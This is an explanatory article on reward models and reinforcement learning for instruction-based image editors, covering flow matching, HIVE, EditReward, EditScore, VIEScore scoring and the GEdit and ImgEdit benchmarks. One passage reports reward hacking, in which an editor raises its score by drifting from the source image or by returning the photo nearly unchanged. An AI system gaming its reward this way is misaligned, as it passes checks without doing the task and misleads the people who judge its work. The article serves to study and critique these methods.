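# Reward models and reinforcement learning for instruction-based image editors

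## What is an instruction-based image editor, and why train one with rewards?

An instruction-based image editor is a generative model that takes a picture and a written request and returns a changed picture. The user can write "remove the hat" without outlining the hat or describing the finished image. The definition in *CheckDistill* (2026), a paper on scoring edits, requires the editor to make the requested change and preserve everything unrelated to it. For example, if the picture shows a street with a blue car parked outside a shop and the instruction is "make the car red", the editor must change the car's color and leave the rest of the street as it was.

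*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) trained an editor on examples generated with the language model GPT-3 and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first study to learn editing from human instructions. Later editors such as Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit interpret the request with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Since 2025 researchers have added a training stage in which another model scores the editor's own attempts. The benefit of this stage depends on how the editor generates images and what it has already learned from examples.

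### Flow matching

Most of the editors in this research use flow matching, a way of training a network to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Each training example starts from a finished image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁ of the same size. The training procedure picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the image, and at t = 1 it is noise. As t grows, the mixture moves from image to noise in a straight line, so its velocity is the same everywhere on the line: x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture xₜ, the time t and a condition c, and it has to predict that velocity. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction:

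L = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

For example, suppose one number is 0.8 in the finished image and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture recovers the image value: 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

The network is not given x₀, so it estimates the velocity from the mixture. Near t = 1, the mixture could have come from almost any image, so the estimate is a blurry average over the possibilities, but it sharpens as t falls. The editor therefore starts from pure noise at t = 1, predicts a velocity, takes a small step back along it, and repeats until t = 0. Different noise leads to a different picture, so an editor given the same street photo and instruction eight times may return eight different cars, some of which are still blue.

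For editing, the condition c contains the instruction and the source image. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Step1X-Edit*, supply the source in two ways. A vision-language model processes it together with the instruction and passes on a compact representation of the requested edit. An encoder also turns the source into tokens (small vectors, each standing for a part of the picture), which sit alongside the noise tokens and keep fine detail available at every step. Generation still begins from noise, not from the photograph, so the editor redraws the whole street, including the parts that nobody wanted to change. It has to learn from training that most of the new picture should match the source.

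### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

Editors first learn this through supervised fine-tuning on triples of a source image, an instruction and a target image. The target replaces x₀ in the loss above. Pairs of photographs that differ only in the requested edit are rare, so researchers generate triples. Liu and colleagues generated more than 20 million and kept just over 1 million after vision-language models and human annotators had filtered them. For colour changes, their pipeline detects an object, estimates its depth and uses an image generator to produce a new version with the same shape but a different appearance. Ye, He and colleagues (2025) built the 1.2 million pairs in *ImgEdit* in a similar way, using GPT-4o to write the instructions and grade the results.

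The target image for "make the car red" is therefore usually another model's attempt at a red car. Many shades of red would satisfy the user, but the loss measures distance from the shade in the target image.

*UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes two weaknesses to this kind of training: editors overfit to the patterns in their data and fail on requests outside them, and they learn to ignore complicated instructions and reconstruct the input. The paper cites earlier work for the copying but gives no source for the overfitting, and it doesn't measure either one separately. The loss makes the copying easy to understand. If the car fills a twentieth of the photo, the other nineteen twentieths of the target are the same as the source, so an editor that only copies already gets most of the picture right. Some datasets encourage copying even more. Ye and colleagues found that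 the edited region covers less than 1% of the image in 16% of the samples from AnyEdit (2.5 million pairs) and 9% of those from UltraEdit (4 million pairs).

The loss also does not match what people want. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning fits curated pairs. Human preferences over finished edits play no direct part in it. A slightly darker red across a car's bodywork can increase the loss more than a few garbled letters on a small shop sign, although most users would mind the letters more.

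### What a reward adds

A reward model scores an edited image using the source image and the instruction, without needing a target image. Li and colleagues could therefore train their editors on 27,572 source images with instructions but no finished edits. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EditScore*, prepared 60,000 such image-instruction pairs for training an editor. Their reward model still had to learn from edited images with scores, but once trained, it can score any number of new images.

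Those new pictures can be unlike anything in the data. If the editor produces a red car with a convincing reflection in the wet road, a reward model can give it a high score even if no training target contained such a reflection. Luo and colleagues expect editors to find better strategies through trial and error than a fixed dataset contains. Almost any procedure that returns a number can also serve as the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main attractions of reinforcement learning, which can use scores from rule-based checks and automated graders even though they provide no usable gradient.

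Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, and most of it carries over to editors easily:

- The **policy** is the model in training, here the editor. For each source image and instruction it defines which outputs are likely and which are unlikely.
- **Policy optimization** changes the editor's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely and outputs with a low reward less likely.
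- Training is **online** when the current version of the editor produces the outputs that the reward model scores, and **offline** when the outputs and judgments come from a collection that somebody made beforehand.

In online training, the editor makes several attempts at the same edit, for example eight attempts at the red car. The reward model scores all eight, the training algorithm shifts the editor towards the better ones, and the updated editor makes the next attempts. Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, the two algorithms that come up most often for flow-based editors, both follow this loop but differ in how they use the scores to update the editor's weights. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs in which people or a model preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other.

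Offline training takes less compute, but its judgments go out of date. Suppose the collection mostly shows editors that left the car blue. Once the editor in training reliably paints the car, it can learn little from those pairs, and if it now paints the headlights red as well, there may be no pair that covers that mistake. Li and colleagues make this argument against static preference data and chose online training, which requires a model to score every new batch of images. They reserved one machine with eight A100 GPUs only for scoring and used three to nine more such machines for training.

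Ma and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning with a simpler use of a reward, which is to generate many outputs and keep only the best. That works if good outputs are already fairly common, whereas policy optimization makes them more common. But if none of the eight attempts is redder than the others, policy optimization can't learn from their scores how to make a car red. Reinforcement learning for editors therefore almost always starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already made competent.

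The other danger is reward hacking, in which the editor raises its score without doing the task better. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the edited images departed from the source, as if the red car had ended up on a different street. A 7-billion-parameter reward model reduced the problem. An editor can also make the opposite mistake and return the photo almost unchanged, which earns the highest score for preservation.

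Li and colleagues call their training framework Edit-R1. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (Guo et al., 2026) uses the same name for a different framework with a different kind of reward model.

### Three qualities that pull against each other

Researchers mostly judge an edit by three qualities. Instruction following is how fully and correctly the editor made the requested change. Preservation is how well it left alone everything that should not change. Visual quality is how realistic and free of artifacts the edited image is, regardless of the instruction.

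An exact copy of the street photo preserves everything and looks as real as the original, but the car is still blue. An editor that makes larger changes will turn the car red more often, but it may also change the light on the pavement or the lettering over the shop door. Visual quality can also conflict with preservation. If the editor recolors only the pixels inside the car's outline, the car looks pasted on, because the shop window behind it still reflects a blue car. It is unclear from the instruction whether changing that reflection is part of the edit or damage to the rest of the photo.

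The right balance also depends on the request. "Turn this photo into a watercolour" should change nearly every pixel, so preservation here means keeping the car's shape and its place in the street. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* gives this variation between types of edit as one reason editing rewards are hard to calibrate.

The names of the qualities differ from paper to paper, and "consistency" is the most confusing. Luo and colleagues use it to mean only preservation. In VIEScore, the grading scheme behind one of the two main benchmarks, "semantic consistency" covers both instruction following and preservation.

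### How the benchmarks score an edit

Older evaluations used fixed formulas to measure the similarity between images, or between an image and a text. Ye and colleagues note that these measures agree poorly with human judgment. Two benchmarks from 2025, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, instead use a vision-language model as the grader, and papers on rewards often report results on them.

Liu and colleagues published GEdit-Bench together with Step1X-Edit. They collected more than 1,000 requests that people had posted on sites such as Reddit, removed near-duplicates and kept 606, in 11 categories that range from changing a colour to retouching a portrait. Each request is available in English and Chinese. Scores run from 0 to 10. A later benchmark, *GEditBench v2* (2026), adds tasks such as chart editing and camera motion, and its results are not comparable with those on the original.

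The scores on GEdit-Bench follow the scheme of Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*. The grader first receives the source image, the edited image and the instruction, and gives two marks from 0 to 10: one for the success of the edit, and one for over-editing, where 10 means a minimal yet effective change. It then receives the edited image alone and marks its naturalness and its freedom from artifacts. Ku and colleagues withhold the source at this point for an empirical reason. When they included it, the correlation between the quality marks of GPT-4V (an earlier OpenAI model) and those of human raters fell from 0.43 to 0.23. The overall score combines the lower mark from each pair:

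overall = √( min(edit success, over-editing) × min(naturalness, artifacts) )

The marks below are invented, but they show what the formula does to four possible results for the red car.

| Result | Edit success | Over-editing | Naturalness | Artifacts | Overall | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Red car, but relit street and garbled sign | 10 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 | 7.25 |
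| Flat red patch over the car | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Clean edit | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.75 |

A plain average would rank the useless copy above the flawed but genuine edit. Under the VIEScore formula, one very low score is enough to make the overall score low. This is also why the average overall score in published tables is often lower than both of its parts, which can look like an error. Step1X-Edit scores 7.13 for semantic consistency and 7.00 for visual quality on the English requests, but only 6.44 overall. The formula applies to each image separately, and an image with one very low score reduces the overall average more than it reduces the average for either part.

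The formula depends on the accuracy of the marks. Ku and colleagues compared VIEScore with human ratings of eight text-guided editing methods, all from 2023 or earlier. With GPT-4o as the grader, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38, close to the 0.42 between one person and another. With GPT-4V it was 0.25, and for a standard measure of perceptual distance between images it was 0.11. They also found that the graders often missed small edits and treated two pictures as identical when people could see a successful change. A correct edit to a distant car might therefore get a zero, the same mark as an unedited copy of the input image.

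Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Liu and colleagues used an OpenAI model (GPT-4o in their text, GPT-4.1 in their table captions), then repeated the grading with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With Qwen, Step1X-Edit's score rose from 6.44 to 7.07 and InstructPix2Pix's from 3.22 to 4.58. A difference of a few tenths between two editors means little unless the same model graded both.

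Liu and colleagues also asked 55 people to rate the outputs of four systems. On the requests for which every tested system had returned an image, people preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash and put the Chinese system Doubao last. The automatic scores for the English requests put GPT-4o first, Doubao second and Gemini last. Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's popularity to how well it kept people and objects recognisable. On the full set of requests, the human raters also put GPT-4o first, but their preference for Gemini on the smaller set suggests that preservation may matter more to users than it counts in the automatic score.

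ImgEdit-Bench, from Ye and colleagues, has a main suite of 734 cases in nine tasks, including adding, removing and replacing objects. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade each edit from 1 to 5 on instruction following, the quality of the edited region and the preservation of detail. The marks for quality and preservation can't exceed the mark for instruction following. If the car is still blue and instruction following gets a 1, preservation also gets a 1, even if the street is perfectly preserved. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 as the grader, InstructPix2Pix scored 1.88 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 4.20.

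The same kind of model thus often provides both the training reward and the final score. Luo and colleagues built their reward model on the VIEScore scheme, so an editor trained with it is trained to maximize nearly the same quantity that GEdit-Bench measures. A higher score after such training may reflect better edits or a closer fit to how vision-language models grade, and only human comparisons can distinguish the two.

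## How is a reward model trained on human preferences over edits?

Training a reward model on people's judgments can bring its scores closer to what they want. Annotators rank or grade several edits of the same photo, and the model learns to give higher scores to the edits they preferred. *HIVE* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach with a small collection of judgments, two years before most of the research on editing rewards. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) used a much larger collection, in which annotators gave two marks instead of one ranking, and a loss that allows for unreliable answers.

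### HIVE: one score from ranked edits

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned an InstructPix2Pix-type editor on 1.45 million generated examples. The editor then produced five results for each of 3,634 image-instruction pairs, and an annotator ranked the five from best to worst. The annotator could also report a problem with the set: none of the results followed the instruction, all looked the same as the source, all went beyond the request, all looked alike, or the images contained harmful content. Zhang and colleagues excluded every set with a reported problem, which left 1,412 sets. They used 1,285 of these for training and the rest for validation.

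Wu and colleagues list HIVE's data at about 3,600 items, but the reward model was trained on just over a third of them. Each ranking of five images contains ten pairs, so the training data held roughly 12,850 comparisons. The discarded sets also point to a limit of the method, since Zhang and colleagues report that HIVE does not help when the original editor gives the same wrong result every time.

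The reward model started from BLIP, an earlier vision-language model trained on captioned images. An image encoder turns the source and edited images into vectors and joins them. A text encoder then processes the instruction together with these vectors, and a final linear layer turns the result into a single number, the reward. Training changed only the last layer of each encoder. Zhang and colleagues hoped that what BLIP had learned about matching words to images would carry over from captions, which describe one image, to editing instructions, which describe the difference between two.

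To train on rankings, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the scores of two edits, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss for each pair is −log P for the annotator's order. If the annotator preferred A and the model scores A higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

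The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. In editing, the constant can differ between requests, because annotators only compared edits of the same photo with the same instruction. A model could add 5 to the score of every version of the red car and nothing to any version of "turn this photo into a watercolour" without changing the loss. A score of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning. Training directly supports the model's ranking of eight red cars, but only indirectly supports comparing a red car's score with a watercolour's.

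### How HIVE used its reward

Zhang and colleagues wanted a high average reward from an editor that still resembled the original one. They wrote this as a reward minus a penalty:

average reward − η · KL(new editor ‖ original editor)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new editor's distribution of outputs has moved from the original editor's, and η sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In the distribution that maximizes this expression, the probability of each edited image is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/η). Good edits become more likely and bad ones less likely, but an edit that the original editor would never have made stays impossible.

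Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to score the target images in their existing training data rather than train online. Online training would have required generating a complete image for every update, with up to 1,000 denoising steps, and ordinary fine-tuning already took more than two days. They tried two ways of using the scores in supervised fine-tuning.

The first method multiplies the loss on each example by e^(reward/η). With η = 1, a target image with a reward of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The second method sorts the examples into five equal groups by reward and adds a sentence to the editor's input, from "The image quality is one out of five" up to "five out of five". The editor still learns from the bad examples, but as examples of poor quality. When somebody uses the finished editor, the added sentence is always "The image quality is five out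 of five".

People liked the results of the two methods about equally, and Zhang and colleagues chose the added sentence for their main experiments. They tested it on 200 real photographs with five instructions each, and three people voted on every comparison. HIVE received about 25% more votes than an editor trained on the same data without human feedback. That editor received about 30% more votes than the original InstructPix2Pix, so the extra data alone made a similar difference. For instructions that begin with "add", human feedback increased the success rate from 23.5% to 28.7%.

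The sentence also worked better than the reward itself. HIVE with the sentence received 25.8% more votes than a version that was given the raw number and asked for the highest value at use. Zhang and colleagues suspect that conditioning on the very highest reward leads to overfitting. *Multi-Reward as Condition for Instruction-Based Image Editing* (Gu et al., 2025) later extended the idea to several reward scores plus written descriptions of what was wrong with each training example. At use, its editor receives the highest value for every score and no description of faults.

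### The data behind EditReward

Wu and colleagues collected 9,557 image-instruction pairs. More than half (5,611) came from Emu Edit, and most of the others came from MagicBrush, AnyEdit and the benchmarks GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench. For each pair, they generated 12 candidate edits with recent open editors, then picked seven at random for annotators to grade.

The paper gives inconsistent numbers of editors and data sources. Its introduction mentions seven editors and twelve sources, but both descriptions of the dataset list six sources and the same six editors: Step1X-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit, BAGEL, Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2. The introduction probably confuses these figures with the numbers of candidates graded (seven) and generated (twelve).

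Seven edits form 21 pairs, and 9,557 times 21 is 200,697. The "over 200K" preference pairs in the abstract presumably come from this calculation, in which case they include pairs that annotators graded equally. Annotators made fewer separate judgments than that, with two marks for each of about 67,000 images.

Trained annotators scored each edit from 1 to 4 on visual quality and on instruction following. Visual quality covers physical plausibility, freedom from artifacts and general appeal. Instruction following covers whether the editor understood the request, carried out every part of it and left everything else alone, so preservation has no separate score. An unchanged image also loses marks for instruction following.

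This has consequences for the red car. The marks below are invented, but they follow the descriptions that Wu and colleagues gave their annotators.

| Result | Instruction following | Visual quality | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Red car, but the street has changed noticeably | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only half the car is red, street intact | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
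| Clean edit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The damaged street and the half-painted car get the same marks, although the first edit fails to preserve the scene and the second fails to finish the change. A reward model trained on these marks can't directly distinguish the two faults. The copy ties with two real attempts at the edit when ranked by the mean, but comes last when ranked by the minimum.

Three annotators graded each image in the paper's benchmark, EditReward-Bench (Waterloo), which shares its name with a different benchmark from the EditScore paper. Only one annotator graded each image in the training data, but Wu and colleagues report agreement for both, presumably from the samples they cross-checked during annotation. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It counts grades of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than grades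 of 1 and 4. Over all the data, alpha was 0.668 for instruction following and 0.597 for visual quality.

Wu and colleagues say these values confirm high reliability, which is generous. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested about 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. Agreement on instruction following barely reaches that threshold, and agreement on visual quality falls below it. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements as equally serious, was 0.40 for instruction following and 0.31 for visual quality. People disagree more about how good an edited picture looks than about whether it followed the instruction, and Wu and colleagues take that difference as a reason to give the two qualities separate outputs in the model.

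### A score with its own uncertainty

EditReward starts from a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, either Qwen2.5-VL or MiMo-VL. It receives the source image, the instruction, the edited image and a written description of the grading criteria. A reward head, which is a small network added to the model, turns the model's internal representation into scores. Wu and colleagues trained every parameter, whereas Zhang and colleagues had kept most of BLIP fixed. Wu and colleagues made two passes over the data on eight A100 GPUs and shrank all images to about 448 by 448 pixels, which leaves few pixels for details such as the lettering on a distant shop sign.

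For each of the two qualities, the head outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. The mean is the model's best estimate of the score, and the variance is its uncertainty about that estimate. This design comes from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, a reward model for text-to-image generators. They argue that the plain Bradley-Terry formula treats every prediction with equal confidence, even when the annotators' answer may have been a mistake or a matter of taste.

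Their formula treats each score as a draw from a normal distribution and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all possible draws:

P(A over B) = ∬ sigmoid(r_A − r_B) · N(r_A | μ_A, σ_A²) · N(r_B | μ_B, σ_B²) dr_A dr_B

The loss is again −log P for the order the annotators chose. Suppose A is the clean red car, B is the red car in the altered street, and A's mean is higher by 1. The table shows what the formula gives for different variances when both edits have the same variance.

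| Variance of each score | P(A over B) | Loss if people preferred A | Loss if people preferred B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

When the variances are tiny, a gap of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of about 0.73. This is the highest probability a gap of 1 can give, so greater certainty requires a larger gap. As the variances grow, the probability for the same gap falls towards 0.5.

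The last two columns show why a model would learn to use the variance. A large variance raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.59 on a pair that people judge predictably, but lowers it from 1.31 to 0.81 on a pair where the annotator's choice contradicts the means. The model therefore minimizes its loss by predicting small variances for clear cases and large ones for cases where labels are hard to predict. A few careless labels then have less influence on its scores.

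The two datasets differ in how noisy their labels are. Ma, Shui and colleagues had between 9 and 19 people judge each pair in the main part of their data, and trained on pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators. EditReward's training labels come from one person per image, so they contain no disagreements about the same edit, and the model has to infer uncertainty from conflicting scores on similar edits.

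Wu and colleagues also had to combine two qualities, instruction following and visual quality, into one preference. They tried the mean, the minimum and the sum of the two predicted means, and put the result into the HPSv3 formula. With the mean or the sum, the loss depends only on the two outputs combined, so nothing in the formula ties either output to a particular quality. The paper's appendix has a separate written prompt for each quality, and these prompts may keep the two apart. Even if the combined score predicts preferences well, each output alone may not accurately measure its quality.

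### Splitting ties into opposed pairs

Many pairs tie overall even though the two edits have different strengths. For example, one edit might make the car perfectly red but leave a visible seam, scoring 4 for instruction following and 2 for visual quality, while the other is seamless but too faint, scoring 2 and 4. Wu and colleagues put such a pair into the training data twice, once with the first edit as the winner, which is correct for instruction following, and once with the second, which is correct for visual quality.

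They argue that the apparent contradiction forces the model to learn finer trade-offs, but the loss suggests a simpler effect. If the model gives the first edit a probability of 0.73, the losses on the two copies are 0.31 and 1.31, for a total of 1.62. If it gives 0.5, each loss is 0.69 and the total is 1.39, the lowest possible. Since the labels apply to the combined score, the two copies together teach the model that the edits are about equally good. Discarding the ties would lose this useful information, though it doesn't show the model which edit was better in which respect.

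Wu and colleagues report a smoother training loss with this method. They also compared training on 130,000 pairs without split ties to training on 200,000 pairs with them. Accuracy on GenAI-Bench, a public benchmark of human preferences between pairs of edits, rose from 62.24% to 63.97%. Correlation with human scores on ImagenHub rose from 32.45 to 36.18, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The score on the paper's own EditReward-Bench (Waterloo) fell slightly, from 37.81 to 36.78. It is unknown how much of these changes is due to the ties and how much to the extra data.

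### Which design choices mattered

Wu and colleagues compared five versions of the model, all with the Qwen backbone. The pointwise version learned to predict the sum of an edit's two marks without comparing the edit with any other. The other four learned from pairs of edits. AURORA-Bench, the third public benchmark in the table, focuses on edits that involve actions and reasoning.

| Loss | Reward head | Combination | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | ImagenHub |
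|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | – | – | 49.62 | 42.38 | 13.40 |
| Pairwise | Shared | Mean | 60.17 | 56.75 | 32.65 |
| Pairwise | Separate | Minimum | 59.96 | 57.25 | 30.25 |
| Pairwise | Separate | Sum | 59.63 | 55.19 | 32.93 |
| Pairwise | Separate | Mean | 63.97 | 59.50 | 36.18 |

Switching from pointwise to pairwise training made by far the largest difference. On GenAI-Bench, all four pairwise versions beat the pointwise one by at least 10 points, and the best beat it by about 14. Wu and colleagues conclude that relative preferences are easier to learn than absolute scores. One plausible reason is that annotators differ in how strict they are. If one person's 3 is another person's 2, a model that predicts scores must fit that difference too, whereas comparing two edits graded by the same person cancels it out.

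We can be less confident in the remaining differences. The sum of two scores is twice their mean, so both rank edits in the same order, and the network could cancel the factor of two by halving its outputs. Yet the mean scored 63.97 on GenAI-Bench and the sum 59.63. This gap of over 4 points between two almost equivalent designs probably reflects optimization details or chance variation between training runs, and the table has only one figure for each version. Separate heads did better than a shared head on all three public benchmarks and may well be better, but their advantage on GenAI-Bench, 63.97 against 60.17, is smaller than the gap between the mean and the sum, so this experiment is weak evidence for them.

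The same goes for the minimum, which scored 4 points lower than the mean on GenAI-Bench, although it would penalize a copy of the source more severely. These benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences on a fixed set of edits. They don't test what happens when an editor is trained to produce outputs that score well, so the combination that predicts preferences better may not be the safer reward.

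Wu and colleagues did not include a version trained on pairs with a plain Bradley-Terry loss. Their pointwise version left out both the comparisons and the variances, so it is impossible to tell how much the variances contributed. Backbone size mattered little on GenAI-Bench, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.79 and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 63.97. MiMo-VL, which is about the same size as the larger Qwen model, scored 65.72, higher than every proprietary model in the comparison.

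Training on the human marks clearly improved the model, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 40.48 on GenAI-Bench beforehand. Wu and colleagues report that the trained model still tends to overrate bright, saturated images. It gave one example about 3.8 out of 4, while people gave it 2. They also report that it sometimes gives a high score to an edit that succeeds locally but badly distorts the background, even though the instruction-following mark was supposed to penalize such distortion.

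### Filtering training data without reinforcement learning

A reward model can improve an editor without policy optimization. HIVE used rewards to weight or label its training examples, and Wu and colleagues used theirs to filter out examples. They scored the roughly 46,000 examples in ShareGPT-4o-Image, a dataset of images made with GPT-4o, in about 2.6 GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Step1X-Edit on the highest-scoring examples and tested it on GEdit-Bench, with GPT-4o as the grader. The first three columns of scores are for the English requests.

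| Training data added to Step1X-Edit | Semantic consistency | Visual quality | Overall | Overall, Chinese requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.131 | 6.998 | 6.444 | 6.983 |
| All 46,000 | 7.349 | 6.893 | 6.780 | 6.583 |
| Best 30,000 | 7.632 | 6.890 | 6.962 | 6.888 |
| Best 20,000 | 7.854 | 6.931 | 7.086 | 7.001 |
| Best 10,000 | 7.690 | 6.866 | 6.938 | 6.987 |

Training on the full dataset raised the overall score on English requests by 0.34, and training on only the best 20,000 examples added another 0.31. Keeping the best 10,000 or 30,000 worked somewhat less well. Wu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the reward model can supervise training data. Their explanation is that 10,000 examples are too few for the editor to generalize well, while the lower-ranked examples in the set of 30,000 dilute the good ones.

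The improvement came entirely from semantic consistency, the GEdit-Bench score that covers both instruction following and preservation. Visual quality ended slightly below that of the original editor in every version. The gain was also much smaller for Chinese requests. Training on all 46,000 examples lowered the overall Chinese score from 6.983 to 6.583, while training on the filtered examples raised it only to 7.001. For these requests, the filter mainly prevented the harm caused by training on the full set.

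The gain over the untouched editor may be less exact than its three decimal places imply. The untouched editor's English scores match those in the original Step1X-Edit paper, so Wu and colleagues may have copied them instead of grading the editor again. The increase from 6.780 to 7.086 avoids this problem because they trained both editors themselves. But they did not train an editor on 20,000 randomly selected examples, so part of the increase could come from using a smaller dataset rather than from the reward model's choices, although the overall score was higher than with the full dataset at all three subset sizes.

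The filter also ranked unrelated edits against each other, such as a recoloured car, a watercolour and a removed hat, although the model was trained on annotators' comparisons of edits to the same photo. If the model consistently gives some kinds of request higher scores, the best 20,000 examples will contain more of them. The result on the English requests suggests that scores are at least roughly comparable across requests, but the paper does not report which kinds of edit the filter kept.

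Finally, the 9,557 requests that annotators graded included all 606 in GEdit-Bench, so the reward model had learned human preferences on the same requests later used to test the editor. The editor never trained on those requests, because the reward model scored different images during filtering. The experiment also included no comparison by human raters.

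## How can a vision-language model score edits without human preference labels?

Wu and colleagues needed human ratings of about 67,000 edited images to train EditReward. A general vision-language model can compare two photos and answer questions about them, so other researchers use one to score edits instead. Some use an existing model unchanged, while others fine-tune a small model on scores from a larger commercial model rather than from human annotators. The designs differ mainly in the scoring model's output, which may be a number, a set of probabilities, a list of differences or a verdict on each part of the request.

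### Copying the marks of a stronger model

EditScore, from Luo and colleagues, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters. To build its training data, they had the largest Qwen2.5-VL model write instructions for a varied set of source images. Five editors, picked at random from a pool, attempted each edit, and GPT-4.1 scored the attempts and explained its scores. Luo and colleagues removed requests where even the best attempt scored badly, because no editor could do them. They also removed requests where all attempts scored about the same, because these reveal little about what separates a good edit from a bad one. The training set has about 70,000 samples.

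EditScore uses the two VIEScore prompts, but it has the model write a short justification before its marks and changes the scale from 0–10 to 0–25. The final score is still the square root of semantic consistency times perceptual quality, so a red car with marks of 4 and 9 gets 6.0, while the plain mean is 6.5.

In one case, the instruction was to remove a radiator and turn a black-and-white cat brown. The editor removed the radiator but left the cat with severe orange artifacts. EditScore's output described the cat as now brown and gave the edit 22 for semantic consistency, which was far too high, and 5 for perceptual quality. The formula reduced the effect of the inflated score, giving a combined score of 10.5 where a plain mean would have given 13.5.

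On EditReward-Bench (BAAI), Luo and colleagues' benchmark of expert-ranked edits, the 7-billion-parameter model picked the preferred edit in 60.5% of pairs when it scored edits out of 10 and in 65.9% when it scored them out of 25. Accuracy fell to 62.9% with scores out of 30, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning so many levels. Part of the initial gain probably came from the finer scale producing fewer ties. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the preferred edit gets the higher score, so a tie is always wrong.

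Luo and colleagues also run the model several times on the same edit and average the scores, which vary because each run samples a different justification. Averaging two runs raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model from 65.9% to 71.4%, and averaging four raised it to 72.7%. A single run of the 72-billion-parameter model reached 70.3%.

Averaging is also faster than using a larger model. On four H100 GPUs, the small model scored 37.8 images a second with one run per image and 16.2 with four, while the largest model scored 3.9 with one. Four runs take less than four times as long as one because the model processes the images and the prompt once and reuses the result. When Luo and colleagues trained an editor, scoring all 288 images in a training step four times each took about 18 seconds on eight H100s, roughly a fifth of the step's total time.

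Luo and colleagues liken the justifications to judgments from different perspectives. Averaging the scores reduces random error, but it can't correct an error that they all share. If GPT-4.1 regularly missed garbled lettering on small shop signs, EditScore would learn to miss it too, and four runs would all give the wrong score.

### Reading a score from the model's probabilities

The Edit-R1 framework in *UniWorld-V2* involves no training of the scoring model at all. The prompt contains the two images, the instruction, some requirements for that type of edit, and a request for a rating from 0 to 5. A language model produces text one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Usually the software picks one token and discards the probabilities. Li and colleagues keep the probabilities of the six digits, rescale them to add up to 1,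 and take the weighted mean:

reward = (0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅) / 5

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the digits 3, 4 and 5 for one red car. The weighted mean is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1, which gives a reward of 0.82 after division by 5. For a slightly worse red car, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which give a mean of 3.9 and a reward of 0.78. The most likely written answer is 4 for both cars, so the model would usually treat them as equal. The weighted mean distinguishes them and needs only one token.

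Li and colleagues tested six scoring methods against human judgments. They collected 800 edits of 200 image-instruction pairs and asked people which of two edits was better. If fewer than two of three annotators agreed, two more people judged the pair of edits. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the edit that annotators preferred.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
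|---|---|
| Written score | 60.82% |
| Written score after reasoning | 62.37% |
| Weighted mean after reasoning | 63.40% |
| UnifiedReward, an existing trained reward model | 65.46% |
| Probability of "Yes" to whether the edit succeeded | 67.01% |
| Weighted mean without reasoning | 74.74% |

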